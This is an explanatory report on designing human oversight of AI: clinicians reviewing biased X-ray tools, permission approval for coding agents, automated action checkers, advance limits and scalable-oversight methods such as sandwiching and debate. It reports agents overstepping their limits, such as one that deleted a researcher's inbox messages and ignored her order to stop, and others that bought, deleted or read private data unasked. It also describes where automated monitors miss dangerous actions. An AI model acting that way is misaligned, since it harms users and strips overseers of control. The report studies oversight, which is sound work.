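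Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. That 2.2-point difference could easily be chance, so explanations did not reliably help clinicians notice that the model was biased.

Clinicians failed to catch the AI's bias even though its explanations made the problem visible. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

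*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit, but tested only correct advice. In the study, 222 radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine diagnosed chest X-rays with written advice. Some of the X-rays also had an annotation marking where the condition was visible. Annotations improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.66%, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant.

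That study's title suggests a sharper contrast than its results show. The two gains differ by only about two points, and the main statistical model did not include a test of whether annotations helped one group more than the other. On the hardest case, the annotations seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

Later experiments have produced different results on how much explanations help specialists. In the mammogram experiment reported by AuntMinnieEurope, adding heatmaps cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's advice before judging the mammogram, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they judged first. When the advice came first, the rate for the least experienced pair fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced pair still followed wrong advice in about one case in six.

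This is the strongest evidence that explanations can expose errors, but it comes from six people at one hospital. They read the same mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart, with heatmaps in the last round, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also created the errors by changing the AI's rating. If the heatmap still reflected the original rating, the readers may have noticed a mismatch that a real mistake would not produce.

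Two other studies of specialists also disagree about whether explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that radiologists looking for lung lesions did better with explained AI than with unexplained AI across 5,650 assessments. So did factory workers checking electronic products for defects.

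Written explanations are no more likely to help reviewers. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested two ways of presenting a language model's analysis to people predicting incomes and reoffending. Neither significantly changed their accuracy, their acceptance of wrong advice or their rejection of right advice.

None of these later experiments repeats the test by Jabbour and colleagues on clinicians outside radiology. That test is therefore still the best guide to how the invented hospital's night doctors would respond to an explanation of a wrong AI result.

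### Why a novice may be unable to check an explanation

Reviewers have to check an AI's explanation as well as its recommendation. Suppose the hospital's tool wrongly reports the finding and outlines a pale patch beside a rib to explain why. The consultant has seen thousands of such patches and recognises this one as normal. The junior doctor can see the patch too, but she can't tell whether it is normal, because a real finding would also show up as a pale patch.

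The same outline helps her when the tool is right, because it draws her attention to a shadow she would have overlooked. That may be why the emergency physicians in a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues benefited from correct annotations. It also means that a hospital could run a trial in which the tool is mostly right, see its junior doctors improve, and wrongly conclude that they can now catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, did not test whether its participants could catch errors, because it included only cases with correct advice.

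Explanations can leave people confident in a wrong answer. When Leroy and colleagues tested the autism tool, clinicians who used it with underlined behaviours were highly confident both when its suggestion was right and when it was wrong. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found a hint of the opposite when participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs. Wrong predictions lowered their confidence slightly more when an explanation was included, but this difference was too uncertain to rely on.

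When the AI misses something, there may be nothing to explain, because a "no finding" result comes with no outline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they examined the images less. For "no finding" results, asking the consultant to read the image first is more promising than any explanation, although only the small mammogram experiment above comes close to testing this.

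Looking at more information takes time. Readers in the study that AuntMinnie describes spent 34 seconds on a mammogram with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds on one with none. Some of the difference may be due to the images themselves, since the AI probably marks complicated ones more often.

### Step-by-step explanations and summaries

The form of an explanation also affects how people use it. In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) compared two forms in a study of 14 primary school teachers who used an AI system to mark mathematics answers. One was a staged explanation that showed the marking guideline, the marks available for each step and the AI's reason for awarding or withholding them. The other was a summary that briefly explained why the AI had deducted marks. Both came with a tag for high or low confidence.

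For each of 32 answers, the teachers could either mark it themselves or open the AI's mark and then accept or change it. The researchers balanced the answers between those the AI had marked correctly and those it had not. When teachers opened the AI's mark, they responded as follows:

| Explanation and confidence tag | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staged, high confidence | 57% | 5% |
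| Staged, low confidence | 62% | 14% |
| Summary, high confidence | 64% | 13% |
| Summary, low confidence | 69% | 36% |

With staged explanations, the teachers caught slightly fewer of the AI's errors but rejected far fewer of its correct marks. They were 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong mark as a correct one, versus 4.6 times with summaries.

This ratio determines whether overrides do more good than harm. In a separate test, the AI gave exactly the right mark on 87.8% of questions worth two to four marks, so a teacher needs a ratio of about 7 to improve on the AI's marking. Teachers with staged explanations would reach that ratio, but teachers with summaries would not. On one-mark questions, where the AI was right 98.4% of the time, the ratio needed is about 62, which neither group would reach. These are rough estimates, because the teachers' ratios cover all question types together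 and a teacher who rejects a wrong mark may replace it with another wrong one.

The interviews suggest why the staged version made teachers more accepting. Some took the AI's use of the correct guideline as a sign that its mark was correct, although an AI can apply the right guideline badly. Teachers who were given summaries went back to the pupil's work when they could not see the reason for a mark.

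Summaries were quickest for questions worth one or two marks. On longer questions, teachers who opened the AI's mark and then changed it took 15 to 20 seconds longer with a summary than with a staged explanation. They rated the staged version more mentally demanding, at 5.9 out of 10 compared with 4.9.

The study included only 14 teachers, too few to settle the question, and all of them worked for the tutoring company that funded the research. They had 12 years of experience on average, so the study cannot show how new teachers would respond. A staged explanation might help new teachers learn the marking rules, as Uma and colleagues suggest, or it might simply persuade them to accept the AI's recommendation.

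### Showing how confident the AI is

Showing the AI's confidence in each result lets the reviewer spend her time where the AI is most likely to be wrong. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the results the AI gives with 90% confidence are correct. A hospital has to check the calibration on its own patients before it shows reviewers the confidence scores.

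People respond to such displays. With staged explanations, the teachers accepted the AI's mark without re-marking 84% of the time when the tag showed high confidence and 48% when it showed low confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence levels helped participants follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a confidence score helped people calibrate their trust in the model when estimating housing prices.

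The teachers' results also show that a confidence tag can mislead. Teachers caught fewer of the AI's errors when the tag showed high confidence, and rejected many more correct marks when it showed low confidence. At low confidence, the number of errors they caught for each correct mark they rejected fell from about 12 to 4.6 with staged explanations and from 5 to 1.9 with summaries. A lower ratio is acceptable where the AI is wrong more often, but a low-confidence mark may still be correct. One teacher re-marked an answer because she assumed that low confidence meant the AI had made a mistake.

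Experts may give an AI's probabilities too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own judgments, even though both may rest on the same image.

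In the same experiment, radiologists performed better when they were given contextual information that the AI did not have. The invented hospital's consultants might therefore gain more from seeing the patient's history beside the X-ray than from seeing the tool's confidence.

Trainees are more likely to accept a number they cannot check. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents, doctors training as specialists, with AI estimates of breast cancer risk. On cancers, misleading estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage residents, while residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well with them as with correct ones. Correct estimates did not give early-stage residents the skill they lacked. Residents at that stage who received correct estimates chose the right management for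 92% of cancers but put only 44% in the right diagnostic category.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about confidence displays, because an estimate of risk is the AI's advice, not a measure of how far to trust it. Rainey and colleagues showed student and qualified radiographers the AI's confidence, but always together with its diagnosis, so they could not separate the effects of the two. A confidence tag takes only a moment to read, so the time it adds depends mainly on how many results it prompts the doctor to examine again.

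### Making the reviewer stop and think

Designers can add a step that interrupts quick acceptance of AI recommendations. A *cognitive forcing function* is a measure that disrupts a mental shortcut and makes a person reason more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis and a rule that the doctor must first name an alternative. Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's is also a forcing function.

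The same paper describes earlier research in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw ordinary explanations. But users found the most effective measures the most frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can add to mental load and make performance worse.

Other results are mixed. *First Impressions* cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. *Engaging with AI* tested several kinds of support, including questions meant to make users reflect, and found that users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

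The question probably matters more than the pause. "Why might this result be wrong?" is useful to a consultant, who can think of a skin fold or an old scar that resembles the finding. The junior doctor may have no answer, and she will learn to type something that lets her continue. She can answer a question about facts she can observe, such as whether the image came from the portable machine, whose images the tool often misreads. If she answers "yes", the software could send the case straight to the consultant. This lets even a locum on her first night act on what the hospital knows about the tool, although nobody seems to have tested such specific questions against general ones.

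A step that appears on every case will become routine. If the consultant has to tick a box on each of 100 X-rays, she will soon tick it without thinking. The hospital could require this step only when the tool's result conflicts with her first reading or has low confidence.

### Matching the choices to the overseer

In the invented hospital, the case for reading before seeing the AI's result is strongest for the consultants, because their judgement is worth protecting. The hospital could use the junior doctors' first readings to trigger referrals. It should show explanations to the night doctors only if a test that includes wrong AI results shows that the explanations don't make the doctors' decisions worse. The table summarises what the experiments support, counting trainees and doctors outside the relevant specialty as novices.

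| Choice | Novices | Experts | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Little help if the first judgement is poor. Evidence missing: a large test with wrong advice | Small benefit, measured in two senior radiologists. Evidence missing: a large test with wrong advice | 57 to 92 seconds on cases of about ten minutes |
| Explain the result | Helps when the advice is right. No reliable help against a biased model | Results conflict. The clearest benefit against wrong advice comes from six radiologists | Nine more seconds on mammograms with many AI marks, though explanations may not be the cause |
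| Explain in stages instead of a summary | Evidence missing: the only study had no novices | Fewer false overrides but slightly fewer catches, in 14 teachers | Slower than a summary on short questions and faster on long ones |
| Show the AI's confidence | Evidence missing: a test that separates confidence from the advice itself | Experienced teachers adjusted their reliance but overreacted to low confidence. Radiologists gave AI probabilities too little weight | Little to read. Evidence missing: the time spent on extra checks |
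| Force a moment of reflection | Less over-reliance in some general experiments. Evidence missing: tests of novices in their own jobs | Evidence missing: tests of specialists in their own jobs | Users find the strictest versions cumbersome. Evidence missing: time per case in daily work |

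## Designing the supervision of AI agents

A doctor can check the result from the hospital's X-ray tool before anyone acts on it. An *AI agent* is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out, for example by running programs, sending messages or spending money. By the time an overseer looks at its work, the agent may already have deleted a file or written to a patient. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, warns that users may regain control only after a consequential action has begun, and that an agent may carry on after they try to interrupt it.

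Suppose the invented hospital adds an agent that looks up earlier X-rays, books follow-up scans and writes to patients. It could supervise the agent in four ways, or combine them:

- **Approving each action.** The agent stops before every step and asks for permission.
- **Approving a plan.** The overseer reads the plan once, and the agent then carries it out.
- **Watching and interrupting.** The agent works without asking, while the overseer follows along and can stop it.
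- **Automated screening.** A second AI system checks each action, and people see only some of them.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands, because programmers were the first to use agents widely.

### Approving each action

When a coding agent asks permission for every step, it can make dozens or hundreds of requests a day, and people stop reading them closely. This *approval fatigue* weakens a design that seems the safest because nothing happens without a person's consent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. The figure does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too.

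Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

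Developers who carefully review an agent's code seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who did not (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

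Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a one-line command.

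### How many dangerous commands people catch

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether people catch dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. This was a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed among ordinary cases to measure whether people catch it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

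The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate did not change.

Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but the comparison may exaggerate its effect. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people when fresh and when tired. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

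The testers caught six of the 116 commands the checker missed, so adding them to the checker would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They might have done better if the checker had first filtered out most of the harmless requests.

Anthropic calls the participants professional testers but labels them "paid developers" in its chart, as the programmer Willison (2026) shows in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company does not say how experienced they were or split the results by experience, so the experiment cannot show whether an expert would have caught more than a novice.

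The study also differed from ordinary work because the testers used an environment built for it, not their own code. A mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they had less reason to know which files mattered. A programmer protecting her own project might read more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

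Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands people and the checker stopped in the experiment, but not how many harmless ones they stopped. The company also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was making the checker the default for most of its individual and team customers.

### Approving a plan

An overseer who approves a plan makes one decision instead of many, and she can read the plan in ordinary language. The hospital's agent might propose to find every patient whose report recommends a second X-ray, book the first free slot for each and write to them. A doctor can see that this plan ignores urgency, but she would probably not notice the problem while approving the bookings one at a time.

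Users engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people who routinely approve individual commands are still willing to disagree when they have something they can judge. The difference does not measure how many dangers they catch, because a user may reject a sound plan after changing her mind or because she prefers another approach.

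*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested people working with agents on everyday tasks. Participants could repair a flawed plan, but they sometimes made a good one worse. Taking part in planning also did not make their trust match the plan's quality more closely. Involvement during execution, however, gave the most accurate results on most of the tasks. A hospital that reviewed only the plan would lose that benefit.

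A plan also leaves out details. For example, "Write to each patient" does not show that the agent will send a letter to an old address. The agent may also depart from the plan, so the hospital would need software that stops it when it does. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted this, compared with 34% of the others.

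### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users of coding agents often let the agent run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

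Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. A new user can refuse a step when the agent asks, so she has little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users catch more errors. The study did not count the agent's errors, so nobody can tell what share the interruptions stopped. A person who moves from approving to watching will interrupt more often even if her judgement stays the same, because interruption is now her main way to object. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which agents make more mistakes. And people who find the agent unhelpful may leave before their 750th session.

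People often interrupt agents for reasons other than danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the study's finding that people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had received enough help in 7%. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

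Supervising an AI agent is demanding. In an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that signs the customer up for something. They could pause the agent, take over and then let it resume. Supervision helped avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load, and people and agents together still fell for some of the designs.

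The job also gets harder as agents work for longer. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Some engineers run several agents at once and may struggle to stay attentive, like the person watching a fleet of self-driving cars.

Finally, an agent has to stop when its supervisor interrupts it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She had the expertise to recognise the problem, but her instructions did not control the agent.

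### Screening actions automatically

An automated checker reviews every action it is given, without fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that skips edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files, because these are harmless or easy to reverse. It compares most other actions with the user's messages and a list of prohibited behaviour. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot influence it.

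When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and escalates the decision to a person. This leaves the person far fewer requests to read.

In tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. By the break-even test used for the X-ray tool, blocking at these rates helps if more than about one action in 200 is dangerous. The true threshold is probably lower, because a wrong block usually means the agent has to try again, while a wrong approval could destroy data.

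In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the checker treats this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Such cases are harder to judge than the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment, which may explain why the checker missed fewer of those commands.

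Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose how to supervise these sessions, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer who uses the checker for most work but verifies each action himself when the agent can change live systems. This habit would put more high-risk sessions in the manual group even if he were good at catching errors.

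Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. This advice makes sense only if the reviewer can understand the changes and has few enough to read properly. Willison accepts that the checker is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent confirmation of its security. He doubts that any checker could stop an agent from following a project's ordinary-looking instructions to run a program that secretly steals data.

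### What a non-programmer can judge

Nearly all these studies involve people who work with software, but Yan recruited 113 US adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. It proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, actions that nobody had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages. Every request described the action in plain language, with the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved.

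Yan's participants who approved each action blocked 60% of the overreach and 6% of the required actions. The 60% is much better than the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, although the testers probably knew more about computers. The comparison is only suggestive, because Yan's participants saw 18 requests, more than a third of them unwanted. But it fits the idea that people can judge "permanently delete an old work timesheet" more easily than a line of code that does the same thing.

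Participants were strictest about privacy. Only 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that they were travelling, while 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would welcome it. Some of the approvals that Yan counts as mistakes may therefore reflect what the participants wanted.

Another group used an automated checker that let eight harmless actions through and asked participants to approve or block the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants blocked only 54% of the unwanted actions.

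A non-programmer can say what she wants the agent to achieve, how much it may spend, whom it may contact and which losses she could not accept. She generally can't tell whether a *shell command*, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system, does what the agent says it does. Asking her to approve one makes her responsible for it without giving her any control. If the hospital's agent asked a junior doctor for permission to run a command that moves patient files, neither her medical training nor the consultant's would help her decide.

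Knowledge of the subject is still valuable when someone directs an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An AI model rated each person's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

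Novices' sessions succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate or greater expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure without any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures measure whether people got what they wanted, not whether they caught dangerous actions. The model inferred expertise and success from the same conversations, so a person who wrote precise instructions might have scored higher on both.

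### Setting limits before the agent starts

If an overseer cannot judge an agent's individual steps, she or someone more qualified can decide beforehand what the agent may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the philosophical case for this in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. The research leader loses the benefit of the agent if she approves every reply, but if she only reviews the overall pattern each month, the agent could reveal a confidential result weeks before her review.

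Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor first set out the rules, the values behind them and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards, the supervisor inspects the records and improves the rules for next time. Baum and colleagues see this as a supplement to stepping in during the work, not a replacement, and argue that it is compatible with the EU's AI Act.

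When overseers differ in ability, the main advantage is that the person who sets the limits need not be the one on duty. The hospital's consultants and computer specialists could write the limits during the day, when they have time to think and can talk to each other. The junior doctor would then work under those limits at night without having to understand every command.

In the best experiment on this idea, a third group of Yan's participants set rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They blocked only 40% of the overreach, about 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action, after adjustment.

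The rules failed mostly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". This sent 199 unwanted actions back to them for a decision, and they approved 133. "Never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered. The comparison calls for some caution because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group that set rules, and the day had no real consequences.

"Ask" may still have been reasonable, because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the airport ride the participant needed. A narrower rule, such as one permitting transport payments up to a set amount, could have allowed the ride and blocked the pass. No required action involved private information, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there too. They couldn't know in advance that a "never" rule wouldn't block anything they needed.

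Programmers, by contrast, allow too much. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Anthropic notes that many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

Limits also need software to enforce them. When Yan had an AI model sort agents' tools into plain-language categories, a "never" rule based on the model's labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Denying the agent access is safer, because an agent with no password for the billing system cannot change a bill even if it misreads its instructions.

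The invented hospital might set these limits for its agent:

| Action | Limit set in advance | Overseer's job at night |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a patient's earlier X-rays | Allow, for patients in the department only | None; the software keeps a record |
| Book a follow-up scan | Allow one per patient, with an hour to cancel | Junior doctor cancels a booking that makes no medical sense |
| Write to a patient | Ask, showing the full letter and the recipient | Junior doctor approves, or leaves it for the consultant |
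| Change or delete a report | Never; the agent has no access | None; a consultant makes any change herself |
| Run a command on the hospital's computers | Never, outside a sealed test system | None; a computer specialist reviews requests by day |

The junior doctor sees only bookings and letters, which she can judge from what she knows about the patients. If the agent wrote a hundred letters a night, approval fatigue would return. The hospital would then have to hold routine letters until morning or let the agent send a standard text that it cannot change.

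## Helping overseers who cannot check the answer themselves

Limits set in advance don't help the junior doctor when she can't answer the question herself, such as whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is the finding or part of a rib. She can escalate the image to a consultant, but that helps only if one is available and can read it better than the tool.

*Scalable oversight* is AI safety researchers' term for the wider problem of supervising AI systems reliably even when they know more than their overseers. Most proposals use AI to help the overseer judge an answer. She might question the model, read an AI-written critique of its answer or watch two models argue.

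### How sandwiching works

Such aids are hard to test, because if nobody can check the AI's answers, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a way round this, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. *Sandwiching* uses questions on which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. A test has three steps:

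1. Non-experts supervise the model using the aid under test, without any help from experts.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the answers are right.
3. Experts mark the answers, which shows how well the supervision worked.

The aim is to find a method reliable enough to use when no expert can check the result. The hypothetical hospital could run such a test if its tool read X-rays better than the junior doctors but worse than the consultants.

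### Talking the question through with the model

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest aid, a conversation. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from academic and professional exams or about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each story question. They could ask an AI assistant anything they liked. With its help, they did better than either they or the model did alone:

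| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People talking to the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The experiment was small, with five participants per task. The researchers left out the best one because that person had beaten the model without help and so hardly counted as a non-expert. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which few real overseers get to see. Participants were sometimes overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

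### What the people already knew

The experiment was an early sign that ordinary people might be able to supervise more knowledgeable systems. In *Confirmation Bias*, an AAAI conference paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) offer a less hopeful explanation for part of the result. They reexamined the transcripts and found that people who answered an exam question correctly had sent the model fewer messages, an average of 4.5, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people had asked the model nothing. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

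Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This could raise accuracy without anyone catching an error. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60 from four choices. Alone, she gets about 55 right. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the rest, she gets 40 + 36 = 76 right. A newer model that also knew her 40 answers, and still got 60% of the rest right, would score 76 without her help.

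The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't fit the story questions, whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. Accuracy on those questions had no clear link to the length of the conversation.

### Two experiments on unfamiliar questions

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, using questions they were unlikely to know the answers to. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

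In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. People who only talked to the model got 69% right, significantly less than the model's own 75%. Those who also read the arguments got 73%, about the same as the model.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), breaks these results down. Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of the 192 participants got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. A model that was wrong but consistent would have given them fewer clues.

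People who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The figures imply that participants across both groups rejected wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones. To improve on a model that is right three times out of four, they needed to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones.

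The main experiment gave people more time and better resources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how confident they were in each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and made a final decision. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them research whether its answer was right.

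The guidance did not help. People who had it got 73% right and people without it 74%, while someone who copied GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants said they concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it.

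Poor guidance probably contributed. On questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many of the useful ones would also have taken a long time to follow up.

Ten other people researched the same questions without any AI and averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that GPT-4's answers held anyone back, but seeing an answer first may lower good researchers' scores as well as raise those of weak ones.

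Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to two simple aids, tested on lay people, and say little about scalable oversight in general.

### AI-written critiques

A critique points out possible flaws in an answer so that the overseer doesn't have to find them herself. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) explains that spotting a flaw in a wrong statement may often be easier than confirming that a statement is right. The paper cites earlier research in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read AI-written critiques.

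In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms rather than by finding bugs the model had missed.

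Someone who cannot read code would struggle to do even that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked scientists to assess AI-written criticism of research papers. In a few of their comments, the scientists say that a criticism "seems reasonable" but admit that they are not experts in the method. The criticisms may well have been correct, but agreement from someone without expertise in the method adds little assurance. Few recent trials seem to measure whether critiques help people catch errors.

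### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. A typical experiment runs as follows:

1. The judge gives her own answer and says how confident she is.
2. The researchers assign each model an answer to defend, one true and one false.
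3. The models argue for about three rounds, responding to each other's earlier points. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge gives a final answer.

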